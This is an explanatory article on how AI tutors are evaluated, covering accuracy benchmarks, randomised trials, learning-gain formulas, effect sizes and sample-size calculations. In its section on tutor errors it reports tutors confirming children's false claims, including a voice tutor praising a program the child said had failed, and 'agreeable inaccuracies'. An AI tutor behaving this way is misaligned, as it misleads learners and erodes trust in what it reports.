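# Measuring AI tutors: task accuracy, learning gains, engagement, trust and education benchmarks

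## AI tutors and the terms used to judge them

An AI tutor is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to help a person learn. Some AI tutors talk to the student directly. Others write for a human teacher, who decides what the student sees. Researchers judge AI tutors by how often the model solves problems correctly, how much students use and trust the tutor, how well its replies meet written criteria, and what students can do without it afterwards. The purpose of tutoring is to improve what students can do alone, but this is the hardest thing to measure, so much of the evidence concerns the other measures.

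A student adds 1/4 and 2/3 and gets 3/7 by adding the numerators and then the denominators. One tutor replies with the full solution, converting the fractions to 3/12 and 8/12 and adding them to get 11/12. Another tutor asks whether 3/7 is bigger or smaller than 2/3. It is smaller, which can't be right after adding a positive number, and a student who sees that has found the mistake alone. Neither reply contains an error. Task accuracy is the share of problems a model itself answers correctly. A test of it would give each model only the sum 1/4 + 2/3. Both would answer 11/12 and get the same score.

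The question may not be the better reply, either. A student who has not been taught common denominators may learn more from one worked example than from a question that hints at the method. To find out, someone has to see how the student handles the next pair of fractions.

### Kinds of AI tutor

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer whatever a student types. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, from the National Student Support Accelerator at Stanford University, observes that these chatbots often work as homework helpers or answer engines because their behavior depends on what the user asks for.

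Study modes are settings in those chatbots that change how the model responds. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025. The company says it asks guiding questions suited to the student's goal and level, following instructions that teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts helped write (*New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*, Campus Technology, 2025). Google followed with Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic offers a tutoring tool for college students. Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media told the education news site K-12 Dive that students can switch Study Mode off at any time, so it restrains only those who choose to leave it on.

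A guard-railed tutor does not give students the option of getting the answer from it. The best-known is Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023 inside its mathematics practice site. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe the version they tested in Tennessee schools, which does not supply answers but responds with hints, questions and step-by-step prompts tied to the problem on the student's screen.

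AI can also draft messages for a human tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a 2025 trial at five UK secondary schools that connected LearnLM, a Google model with extra training in teaching, to the chat on Eedi's mathematics platform. An expert tutor read every draft and could send, edit or replace it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform presented the tutor to students as human. Stanford researchers built Tutor CoPilot, which gives the tutor guidance during the chat, whereas LearnLM supplies a single suggested reply, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*.

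Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's AI Hub for Education, says in Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that people hear "AI tutor" and picture a young person talking to a chatbot, though the term covers a range of combinations of human and machine. The evidence differs across that range. The National Student Support Accelerator rates in-person and remote human tutoring as robustly proven, calls the research on AI-assisted human tutors emergent but promising, and lists the effectiveness of AI-only tutoring as unknown.

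Many students already use AI to help them learn. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, which reports on the international test of 15-year-olds, found that 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots for this at least weekly. According to OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, one in five students used AI for schoolwork almost daily and 14% never or almost never did. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 54% of US teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork and one in ten did all or most of it with a chatbot's help. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled 1,054 UK undergraduates for *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* and found that 95% used AI in some way. While preparing assessed work, 61% had asked AI to explain a concept, which is a kind of tutoring, and 12% had pasted AI-generated text directly into their work.

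The companies' own counts are larger and harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that US users sent ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that Khanmigo averages 269,000 interactions per weekday, but that only around 15% of the students with access engage with it.

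### Performance, learning and proxies

Assisted performance is how well a student does while help is available. Learning is measured with an unaided test, which the student takes without the AI. The Eedi trial illustrates the difference. Right after a chat with the supervised LearnLM, 93.0% of students corrected the multiple-choice question they had just got wrong. On the first question of the next unit, which they answered without help, 66.2% were correct. The questions covered different topics, so the drop doesn't measure forgetting. Students also had an advantage on the earlier question, because they had just discussed it with a tutor and had one fewer wrong option to choose from.

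Assisted performance can rise while learning falls. Oreopoulos and Low cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. According to OpenAI, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in Turkey, and the loss was 17%. A second version of the tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints, largely avoided the harm.

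Hints of that sort are scaffolding, which is temporary support that makes a problem approachable while leaving the thinking to the student. Removing the support matters as much as providing it, because solving every problem with hints shows that the hints are good but not that the student can solve problems alone.

Unaided tests take time and need students, so developers and researchers often rely on a proxy measure, something easier to measure that stands in for learning, such as messages sent or task accuracy. A proxy is useful to the extent that it rises and falls with learning, and someone has to check that it does. OpenAI found up to 70 million ChatGPT conversations a week in which people seemed to be testing themselves, for instance by attempting an answer and asking for a check. These people may well have been studying, but OpenAI labels the figures as patterns of use, "not learning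 outcomes".

Khan Academy uses a proxy much closer to the target, next-item correctness, which is whether a student can solve the next problem alone after a chat with Khanmigo. This measure can still overstate how much a tutor helps, since the student gets the next problem within minutes. In a small one-class experiment, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that AI help improved accuracy on the next question, while the effect on a short test a week later was positive but small and imprecise.

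A measure of an AI tutor can describe the model's answers, the tutor's conduct or the student, and the Eedi trial measured all three. The supervising tutors found five factual errors in the 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. They sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. The most common reason for edits, behind 44.3% of them, was pacing, because LearnLM kept asking thoughtful questions after the student had run out of patience. The evidence about students came from the questions they answered afterwards. Tutors edited about a quarter of the messages even though the model made almost no factual errors, so accuracy was not enough to show that the model tutored well. The tutors' approval could not have shown what students learned.

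### Experiments and the size of an effect

Surveys cannot show how an AI tutor affects learning. In OECD data, students who used AI for particular school tasks, such as summarising a text, scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not, a gap equivalent to around a year of schooling. Using AI may have lowered their scores, or students who were already struggling with a text may have been more likely to give it to a chatbot. The OECD cautions that the pattern may reflect who takes up AI and how they use it.

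A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tutor at random. The two groups are then alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so a later difference on the same test comes from either the tutor or chance, and the effect of chance shrinks as the groups grow. In the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low randomised grades rather than students. In each of 18 middle schools, one or two of the three grades used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics session. The remaining grades formed the control group, which shows what would have happened without the tutor.

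A tutor's measured effect depends heavily on what the control group does instead. In the Tennessee trial, the control grades still had remedial lessons, with teacher-led practice and other mathematics software, so the trial compared Khanmigo plus Khan Academy practice with other instruction. It could not separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the Khan Academy practice. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reports an older review's finding that college students using tutoring software finished 0.86 standard deviations ahead of students who had no instruction, 0.37 ahead of those in conventional classes, and 0.25 behind those with a human tutor.

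The standard deviation (SD) in those figures measures how widely students' scores vary. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the SD so they can compare results from tests with different scales. If the control group averages 60 with an SD of 15 and the tutored group averages 65, the effect is a third of an SD, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. An effect of one SD would move the same student to the 84th percentile, and two SDs to the 98th.

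Effects expressed in standard deviations (SD) still depend on the test, and a test that covers exactly what the tutor taught yields bigger effects than a broad one. Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) cites a 1982 review in which human tutoring had an effect of 0.84 SD on tests that the researchers had written themselves and 0.27 SD on standardised tests.

### Bloom's two sigmas and what came after

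The most famous number in the field is 2 SD, or "two sigma". Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, drew it from experiments by two of his doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils to a conventional class, a "mastery learning" class with extra feedback and retests, or a tutor, and taught them probability or cartography for three weeks. The average tutored pupil scored higher than 98% of the conventional class. Von Hippel reexamined the dissertations and judged the effect real, but found that much besides tutoring contributed to it. The tests were narrow and the topics were new to the pupils. Tutored pupils also took extra quizzes, got corrections and sat retests, which by Burke's account gave them about an hour more instruction a week. The mastery class, which had the quizzes but no tutor, finished about 1.1 SD ahead of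 the conventional class, leaving about 0.9 SD attributable to tutoring. Bloom had written that tutored pupils needed very little corrective work, but in the third week of Anania's experiment their scores rose 30 percentage points between the first quiz and the retest.

Meanwhile, developers were trying to close the gap with software. Early programs reacted only to a student's final answer. Intelligent tutoring systems, which came out of AI research in the 1970s and 1980s, responded to each step of a solution with hints from a database of expert knowledge. VanLehn (2012), tabulating results from his 2011 review, gave effects of 0.79 SD for human tutors, 0.31 for answer-based programs and 0.76 for step-based ones. Systems that intervened at a still finer grain reached only 0.40, so more interaction did not reliably mean more learning. Kulik and Fletcher found a median of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations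 of intelligent tutoring systems, but the size depended heavily on whether researchers used a local or a standardised test. They also note another review that found almost no effect (about 0.05 SD) in school mathematics. Estimates for human tutoring came down too. A 2020 analysis of 96 randomised studies, which Oreopoulos co-wrote, found an average of 0.37 SD, and no study reached two sigma. A 2026 synthesis by Susanna Loeb and Carly Robinson, reported in Stanford SCALE's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?*, gives a range of 0.29 to 0.37 SD across such reviews.

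Roughly 0.3 SD is therefore a sensible but demanding yardstick for an AI tutor. Matthew Kraft's 2020 review found that most educational interventions produce 0.1 SD or less, and Oreopoulos and Low put mathematics practice software without conversational AI at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. Human tutoring is also expensive. Saga Education, which gives high-school students 45 minutes a day with a trained tutor and one classmate, raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD at a cost of $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. The Khanmigo programme in Tennessee cost about $15 per student, so an effect well short of 0.3 SD could still be good value, provided it was measured on a broad test that students took alone.

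## Why solving problems correctly does not show that a model can teach

People who judge a tutor by its task accuracy usually start from the true premise that nobody can teach what they do not know. They then argue that a model that knows more will explain better, because a good explanation is mostly a correct solution with the working shown. By this reasoning, the model with the best score on an algebra test should make the best algebra tutor.

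The 2024 paper *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 participants worked on mathematics with help from ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The help consisted of worked solutions, so the researchers concluded that effective automatic tutors will come in the subjects where a model "can score highly on tests". People can evidently learn from correct worked solutions, but the experiment did not compare a more accurate model with a less accurate one, so it cannot show that learning increases with a model's test score.

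### Solving scores and teaching scores

Yao, Zheng and Li, in *Beyond Helpfulness*, compared how well eight models solve problems with how well they teach. They used public results from MathTutorBench, a benchmark that covers both solving school mathematics problems and replying to students who have made mistakes. Several models' ranks changed noticeably between solving and teaching. The correlation between the two was 0.421, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Squared, this means that about 18% of the variation in teaching scores goes with solving scores.

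Eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely. Its standard 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.87, so the true relation might be moderately negative or very strongly positive. One unusual model can also change the figure a lot. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for eight models, and the correlation between problem solving and the main teaching task across them is about −0.06. Without Qwen2.5-Math, it would be about 0.33. That model, which specialises in mathematics, solved 88% of the problems, but an automatic scorer preferred its replies to a human teacher's only 6% of the time.

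Adding more models to a comparison helps only if they are similar to the ones people are choosing between. *BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on a mathematics test with scores on a test of reasoning. Among 188 mostly well-known models the correlation was −0.635, so models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other. Across all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard it was about +0.5. Most of the reversal came from the mix of model sizes, because larger models generally do better on both tests. For tutoring, accuracy is probably a fair guide for choosing between a tiny model and a huge one, but a weaker guide for choosing among several large ones, which is the choice a school is more likely to face.

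Comparing particular pairs of models is more informative than the correlation. In Macina and colleagues' results, LearnLM-1.5-Pro solved 94% of the problems and the small LLaMA3.2-3B solved 60%, yet the scorer rated each model's replies above the teacher's 64% of the time. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained for education beat an untuned 27-billion-parameter model on the same kind of task, 75.8% to 57.2%, but lost to it on the tutoring benchmark TutorBench, 46.7% to 58.6%. So the order also depends on how a benchmark defines good teaching. MathTutorBench's scorer gives higher scores to questions and hints than to direct explanation, so a model that writes out a clear worked example will tend to lose even when the student needed one.

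Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between knowing a subject and teaching it, as do Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *From Solver to Tutor*, which found that leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles. "Trade-off" may be too strong a word, because LearnLM had the best solving score of Macina and colleagues' eight models and shared the best score on the main teaching task. Two smaller models that developers had tuned for tutoring scored 37% and 39% on that task, well below a general LLaMA model of about the same size (61%). *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) does report that training on tutoring dialogues weakens a model's own problem solving. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) treats the balance between solving and teaching as something developers can adjust during training.

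All of these teaching scores rate replies and don't measure what students learned. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies that compared students who used AI with students who did not. GPT-4 did markedly better than GPT-3.5 on reasoning benchmarks, so if accuracy predicted how well a model teaches, GPT-4's users should have shown a larger advantage over their control groups. Their advantage was 0.329 SD, compared with 0.455 SD for GPT-3.5's users, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.276). Results did differ significantly by the teaching method used with the AI (p = 0.038). The comparison between models is rough because they appeared in different studies of different courses, and two-thirds of the pooled results came from students' ratings of themselves.

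### Practice with the AI, exams without it

Experiments that take the AI away before the exam test teaching more directly. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a Turkish high-school trial in which practice with GPT-4 led to lower exam scores. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with questions that each closely matched a practice problem.

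Only the practice period differed between groups, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three versions. Control classes had their notes and textbooks. GPT Base classes also had a chat window running GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor classes had the same window with hidden instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. Those instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both from teachers. The estimated scores, out of 100, were:

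| Group | Practice, with the AI available | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

Students who practiced with either chatbot scored higher than the textbook group during practice, but not on the exam. The 17% loss was 5.4 points, or about 0.2 SD, which is larger than the gain from most educational interventions, though the test closely matched the lesson.

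GPT Tutor was more guarded about giving answers than GPT Base and also more accurate, because it had the solutions, so the trial alone cannot show how much accuracy mattered. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports a test in which the researchers sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. The students who used GPT Base might therefore have done worse because it taught them mistakes.

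If GPT Base's errors had caused students' lower exam scores, students should have lost most on the exam questions that matched the problems it usually got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no such effect for reasoning errors and only a weak one, significant at the 10% level, for arithmetic errors. Both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount, although high-school students should find bad arithmetic easier to catch than bad reasoning. The researchers concluded that students were copying. The chat logs are consistent with this: students mostly just asked GPT Base for the answer, while GPT Tutor's users learned over the sessions to attempt the problem or ask for help.

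Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions. They ran the test in one school when chatbots were new, using a model that is now long out of date. A current model would get far more than half of those problems right, so a tutor that makes no mistakes is the more relevant case today.

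Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested GPT-5 as an assistant whose instructions contained the solution to every problem, so it was accurate by design. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through an online research platform. In the first experiment, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, with or without the assistant, and then did three more on their own. Those who had the assistant lost it without warning before the last three. Skipping a problem carried no penalty, and the researchers used it as a measure of persistence.

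People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. Part of that gap arose because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and a weak participant with the assistant could pass that filter by copying. In the second experiment they screened people with a short pretest instead, and the gap in solving shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.19 SD. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not. In the third experiment, which used reading-comprehension questions, the AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%.

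The loss in unaided performance therefore appeared in all three experiments. The loss in persistence was significant in two, one of which had the faulty filter. Participants earned the same fee whatever they scored and took the test minutes after practising, so the results don't show whether the harm lasts or how it might differ in a classroom where marks count.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for the few who had not used it. The three groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, and the more motivated ones may have chosen hints. Those who asked for hints did no better than the control group, which solved 77%. Students using GPT Tutor, which gave only hints,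 had also only matched their control group. In both studies, using hints was associated with avoiding the loss, but not with learning more than people who had no AI.

### Why helpfulness gets in the way

A student who adds 1/4 and 2/3 and gets 3/7 needs to practise finding a common denominator. Developers train chatbots to be useful, and for most requests the most useful reply is quick, complete and correct. If the student asks such a model for help with the sum, it writes out the full solution, including the step the student could not do. The student can read the method but does not have to remember it or decide to use it, as an exam would require. Greater accuracy does not solve this problem, because a more accurate model still does the step for the student.

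Researchers who study tutoring software call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. *The Assistance Dilemma* argues that language models resolve it by handing over solutions. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, studied this in ordinary use, collecting 14,637 model replies to 203 students in a university course on AI. They graded how directly each reply helped on a five-level scale, and more than 95% were either "Explaining" or "Solving", both at the high end.

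After Lee and Park controlled for students' earlier achievement and how they conversed, the level of help barely predicted their scores on three later exams. That may be because almost every student got the same high level of help. This result is also a reason not to treat every full explanation as harmful, and the worked solutions in the 2024 experiment did teach. The important thing is probably whether the student then has to use the explanation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, students didn't have to until the last three problems, because they could ask the assistant for help on all the earlier ones.

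Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people also gave up sooner. Getting answers in seconds may change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. People who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either explanation.

### How often tutors are wrong

Accuracy still matters, because a tutor that makes mistakes can teach them to students, and the students who most need a tutor are the least able to notice them. Recent studies report error rates from almost zero to more than a quarter of replies. Much of this variation comes from differences in how hard the tutor's task was and in what the researchers counted.

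The lowest error rate was in the Eedi trial, where about 0.1% of the messages that LearnLM drafted contained a factual error. The model had few opportunities to make such errors because, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, it had the full text of the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models, all now superseded, on college algebra. The models got 85.5% of final answers right when solving problems. When people posing as students asked them for tutoring on the same kinds of problem, reviewers judged 90% of the dialogues to be good tutoring, but only 56.6% were free of errors.

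The drop from 85.5% of problems solved correctly to 56.6% of dialogues without errors does not have to mean that the models got worse when they taught. A dialogue has many messages, and a single mistake in any of them is enough to make it count as incorrect. If each message were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, a ten-message dialogue would be free of errors only about 60% of the time. A model's error rate on problems therefore understates how often a student will see a mistake in a session. The 90% score for teaching quality does not rule out such mistakes, because a dialogue can look like good teaching and still contain false statements.

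Children's own work is harder for a tutor to handle than a typed problem. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) gave 23 German fifth- and sixth-graders a Gemini voice model from late 2025 that could see their screens as they built programs in Scratch, a language made of visual blocks. Of the tutor's 1,170 replies about the tasks, 17.0% contained a central factual error and another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading. In the 603 replies where there was a mistake to address, the tutor missed it 61.5% of the time. When one child said that nothing had worked, the tutor replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square."

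The same tutor had missed only 15.7% of mistakes in a pilot where a researcher sat in a quiet room and described each mistake at the start. An earlier voice tutor, which two of the same researchers tried with 14- and 15-year-olds learning to program, gave incorrect feedback 28.6% of the time.

In many of the misses in the Scratch study, the tutor said something accurate but did not address the error on the child's screen. Tests of problem solving don't measure this, because they never show the model a student's mistake. Macina and colleagues did show models such mistakes. GPT-4o and LLaMA3.1-70B solved nearly the same share of word problems on their own, 90% and 91%. When the conversation already contained a student's wrong answer, GPT-4o solved 84% and LLaMA3.1-70B solved 19%.

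A 2026 benchmark in propositional logic, *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, found a similar weakness in seven models. They were nearly perfect at recognising the best next step, but they too often approved wrong solutions and rejected valid but roundabout ones, so a student could be told that a correct method is wrong. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) uses the term "agreeable inaccuracies" for replies that confirm a student's false statement or let it pass. Even the tutor with the lowest rate per thousand words produced 40 across its test conversations.

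### Why school tests no longer separate the leading models

MathTutorBench takes its word problems from GSM8K, a set of school problems that Macina and colleagues themselves describe as saturated and contaminated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum and many were probably trained on them. In early 2025, three of their eight models scored between 90% and 94% on these problems, but 63%, 50% and 64% on the main teaching task.

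When scores bunch near the top, the differences between them are mostly noise. A model that solves 97% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so a model that scores 98% may be no better. On Gupta and colleagues' 110 algebra problems, one extra correct answer adds 0.9 points. Bunching also hides any relation between solving and teaching, because algebra scores cannot explain why one model tutors better if every model gets the algebra right. Harder tests would spread the scores out, but success on advanced mathematics is even weaker evidence of how a model will handle a student who adds the denominators when adding fractions.

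Developers can also get much of the accuracy they need from outside the model. GPT Tutor, LearnLM on Eedi, and Liu and colleagues' assistant were all given the solution or an explanation of it. This works when a teacher has chosen the problem in advance, but not when students bring their own questions. In that case, the model's own accuracy still matters.

When tutors have an answer key, the important differences between them are in how they use it, and studies have measured this mostly by rating the tutors' replies. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task.

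## How a learning gain is measured

A learning gain is the difference between two unaided test scores, one from before the teaching and one from after. Some of that difference would appear without the tutor, because students also attend lessons, revise, and get better at a test by taking it once. To measure the tutor's effect, researchers need two equally hard tests and a second group of students who did not have the tutor.

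### Two tests of one skill

Researchers start with a skill narrow enough to test well, such as adding fractions with different denominators. They write two forms of the test, one for before the tutoring and one for after, because some students would remember the answers if the questions were the same. The forms match question by question, so where form A has 1/4 + 2/3, form B might have 2/5 + 1/3.

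Matched forms still differ a little in difficulty. If form B is 5 points harder and every student takes A first, every gain comes out 5 points too small. Giving half the students A then B and the other half B then A corrects this, because gains are 5 points too small in one half and 5 points too large in the other, and the errors cancel in the average. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 27-question forms for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, after pairing every question with one of the same format, subtopic and difficulty.

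The questions also have to be the right difficulty for the students. Someone who scores 26 out of 27 at the start can gain only one mark, however good the tutor is, so Northcutt and colleagues left out anyone who got more than 24 right. Children who start at zero can learn a good deal before they get any question right, and their scores don't show that learning.

### From the pre-test to the last test

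Every student takes one form as a pre-test before the researchers assign students at random to the tutor or the comparison group, so students' group can't affect how hard they try on the pre-test. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, used this order in a four-week trial of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science (the exams students in England take at about 16). Their software randomised each student after a 30-minute baseline test, and control students had no access to the relevant Medly lessons.

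Randomising individual students gives the most information for a given number of people, but a student with the tutor can pass its answers to a classmate without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) seated undergraduates who could use AI in separate rooms from those who could not. The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee assigned whole grades.

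Researchers have to control, or at least record, how long each group works during the teaching. AI can change both how long students spend on a task and how much they learn per minute, and a trial that lets the time vary mixes these two effects. Contractor and Reyes gave their 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and both groups used about the same amount of time.

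Students then take a test without help. This has become harder to enforce, since a student at home can open a chatbot in another tab. Contractor and Reyes tested people in supervised rooms. Northcutt and colleagues tested online, logged each time a student left the test page and dropped anyone who left more than ten times. They concede that these records cannot rule out outside help.

A same-day test measures what students can do while the lesson is fresh. To measure retention, researchers test again after a week or more, preferably with new questions. To measure transfer, they add problems that differ from the practised ones. Students who practised 1/4 + 2/3 might be asked to solve 3/4 − 2/5 or to work out how much flour two part-filled bags hold. A student who has only memorised the steps for one problem format will probably get these wrong.

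### Raw gain and normalised gain

The simplest measure is the raw gain:

raw gain = post-test score − pre-test score

A student who goes from 40 to 55 gains 15 points, and so does one who goes from 70 to 85. Some teachers would say that the second student did better, having had only 30 points left to win. Normalised gain expresses this as the share of the available points that a student won:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

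This gives 15/60, or 0.25, for the student who started at 40 and 15/30, or 0.50, for the one who started at 70. Hake introduced the measure in 1998, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, to compare 62 physics courses that had 6,542 students in total and started from very different levels.

Normalised gain gives more weight to each point gained by students who already know a lot. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) used scores from 4,551 college students to compare it with effects in standard deviations. The two measures led to different conclusions about learning and equity, because normalised gain favours groups with high pre-test scores. Near the top of the scale, small changes in score also produce large values. A student who goes from 90 to 95 gets 0.50, while one who slips from 90 to 80 gets −1.0. A group's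 result also depends on whether it is averaged from individual gains or calculated from average scores. The two students' gains of 0.25 and 0.50 average 0.375, but their average scores (55 before and 70 after) give 15/45, or 0.33.

Neither formula includes a comparison group. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, an AI mathematics tutor. Students with Rori answered 5.13 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while the control group improved by 2.12 questions through ordinary lessons and familiarity with the test. Rori's contribution is the difference, 3.01 questions, so about two-fifths of the raw gain would presumably have happened without it.

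### The effect in standard deviations

Written out, the effect in standard deviations (SD) is:

effect = (mean of tutored group − mean of control group) / SD

Papers often call the standardised mean difference Cohen's d, or Hedges' g when it includes a correction for small samples. Physics teachers also use g for normalised gain, which is a different measure.

An effect size depends on which standard deviation (SD) the difference between groups is divided by. In Northcutt and colleagues' trial, students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 points more than the control group. Dividing by the SD of students' gains, about 16 points, gives an effect of 0.38 SD, while dividing by the SD of their scores, about 20 points, gives about 0.3 SD. Readers comparing two trials should check that both used the same kind of SD.

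The spread of scores also depends on who took the test. Center for Global Development's *A Standard Deviation of What?* describes a reading programme in Nigeria where children gained a third of a word per minute, an effect of 0.42 SD. Children in a Colombian programme gained five words per minute, but the effect was only 0.17 SD. When most children score zero, scores have little spread, so dividing a tiny gain by that spread makes it look large. Across the studies the organisation collected, one extra word per minute corresponded to between 0.03 and 0.55 SD. Only 23% of the papers reported both the raw and standardised gains.

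Adrian Simpson, of Durham University, argues that ranking programmes by effect size is a mistake, because effect size depends on more than the programme. He still accepts effect sizes for planning studies. Ranking seems defensible when trials use the same test, similar students and the same kind of comparison group, but trials of AI tutors rarely do.

### Adjusting for the pre-test

Randomly assigned groups start out equal only on average. Suppose the tutored group scores 45 on the pre-test and 60 on the post-test, while the control group goes from 50 to 60. Comparing post-test scores gives an effect of zero, while comparing gains gives an effect of 5 points.

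The usual answer is analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, which estimates from the data how strongly the pre-test predicts the post-test:

post-test = a + b × pre-test + effect × (1 if tutored, 0 if not) + error

If b is 0.7, a group that starts 5 points lower should finish 3.5 points lower. The tutored group finished level, so the effect is 3.5 points. Comparing post-test scores amounts to setting b to 0, and comparing gains to setting it to 1. In practice b is usually below 1, because a low pre-test score is partly bad luck, and unlucky students tend to do better next time without help.

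Measurement error affects gains much more than it affects scores. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) cites an estimate that measurement error made up 17% of the variance in test scores but 84% of the variance in gains. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the stable differences between students, but the gain still carries the errors of both tests.

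Northcutt and colleagues adjusted for starting scores because the students who got human tutors happened to start about five points behind those who got AI. The adjustment lowered the average gain with human tutors from 15.6 to 14.9 points.

### How many students a trial needs

A study with too few students can miss a real effect by chance. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

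With n students in each group, chance moves the difference between the groups by a typical amount of √(2/n) SD, the standard error. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. For that to happen four times in five, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives:

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²

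Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD takes 15.7/0.30², or about 175 students per group. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD takes about 1,570, nine times as many. It is safer to plan for the smaller effect, since Kraft reports an average of only 0.06 SD across 141 large randomised trials in education. Detecting that would take about 4,400 students per group.

Researchers need fewer students if they give a pre-test, because the differences in post-test scores that the pre-test predicts no longer count as noise. If the pre-test explains a share R² of the variance in post-test scores, they need only 1 − R² times as many students, or half as many when R² is 0.5.

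Randomising whole classes raises the number. Classmates share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores resemble each other, and a 25th student from the same class adds less information than a student from somewhere else. For classes of m students whose scores correlate at ρ (rho), the researchers have to multiply the sample by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.10, this is 1 + 24 × 0.10, or 3.4. The table gives the number of students needed in each group, rounded to the nearest five.

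| True effect | Individual students, no pre-test | Individual students, pre-test with R² = 0.5 | Whole classes, no pre-test | Whole classes, same pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 175 | 85 | 595 | 295 |
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 195 | 1,335 | 665 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 785 | 5,335 | 2,670 |

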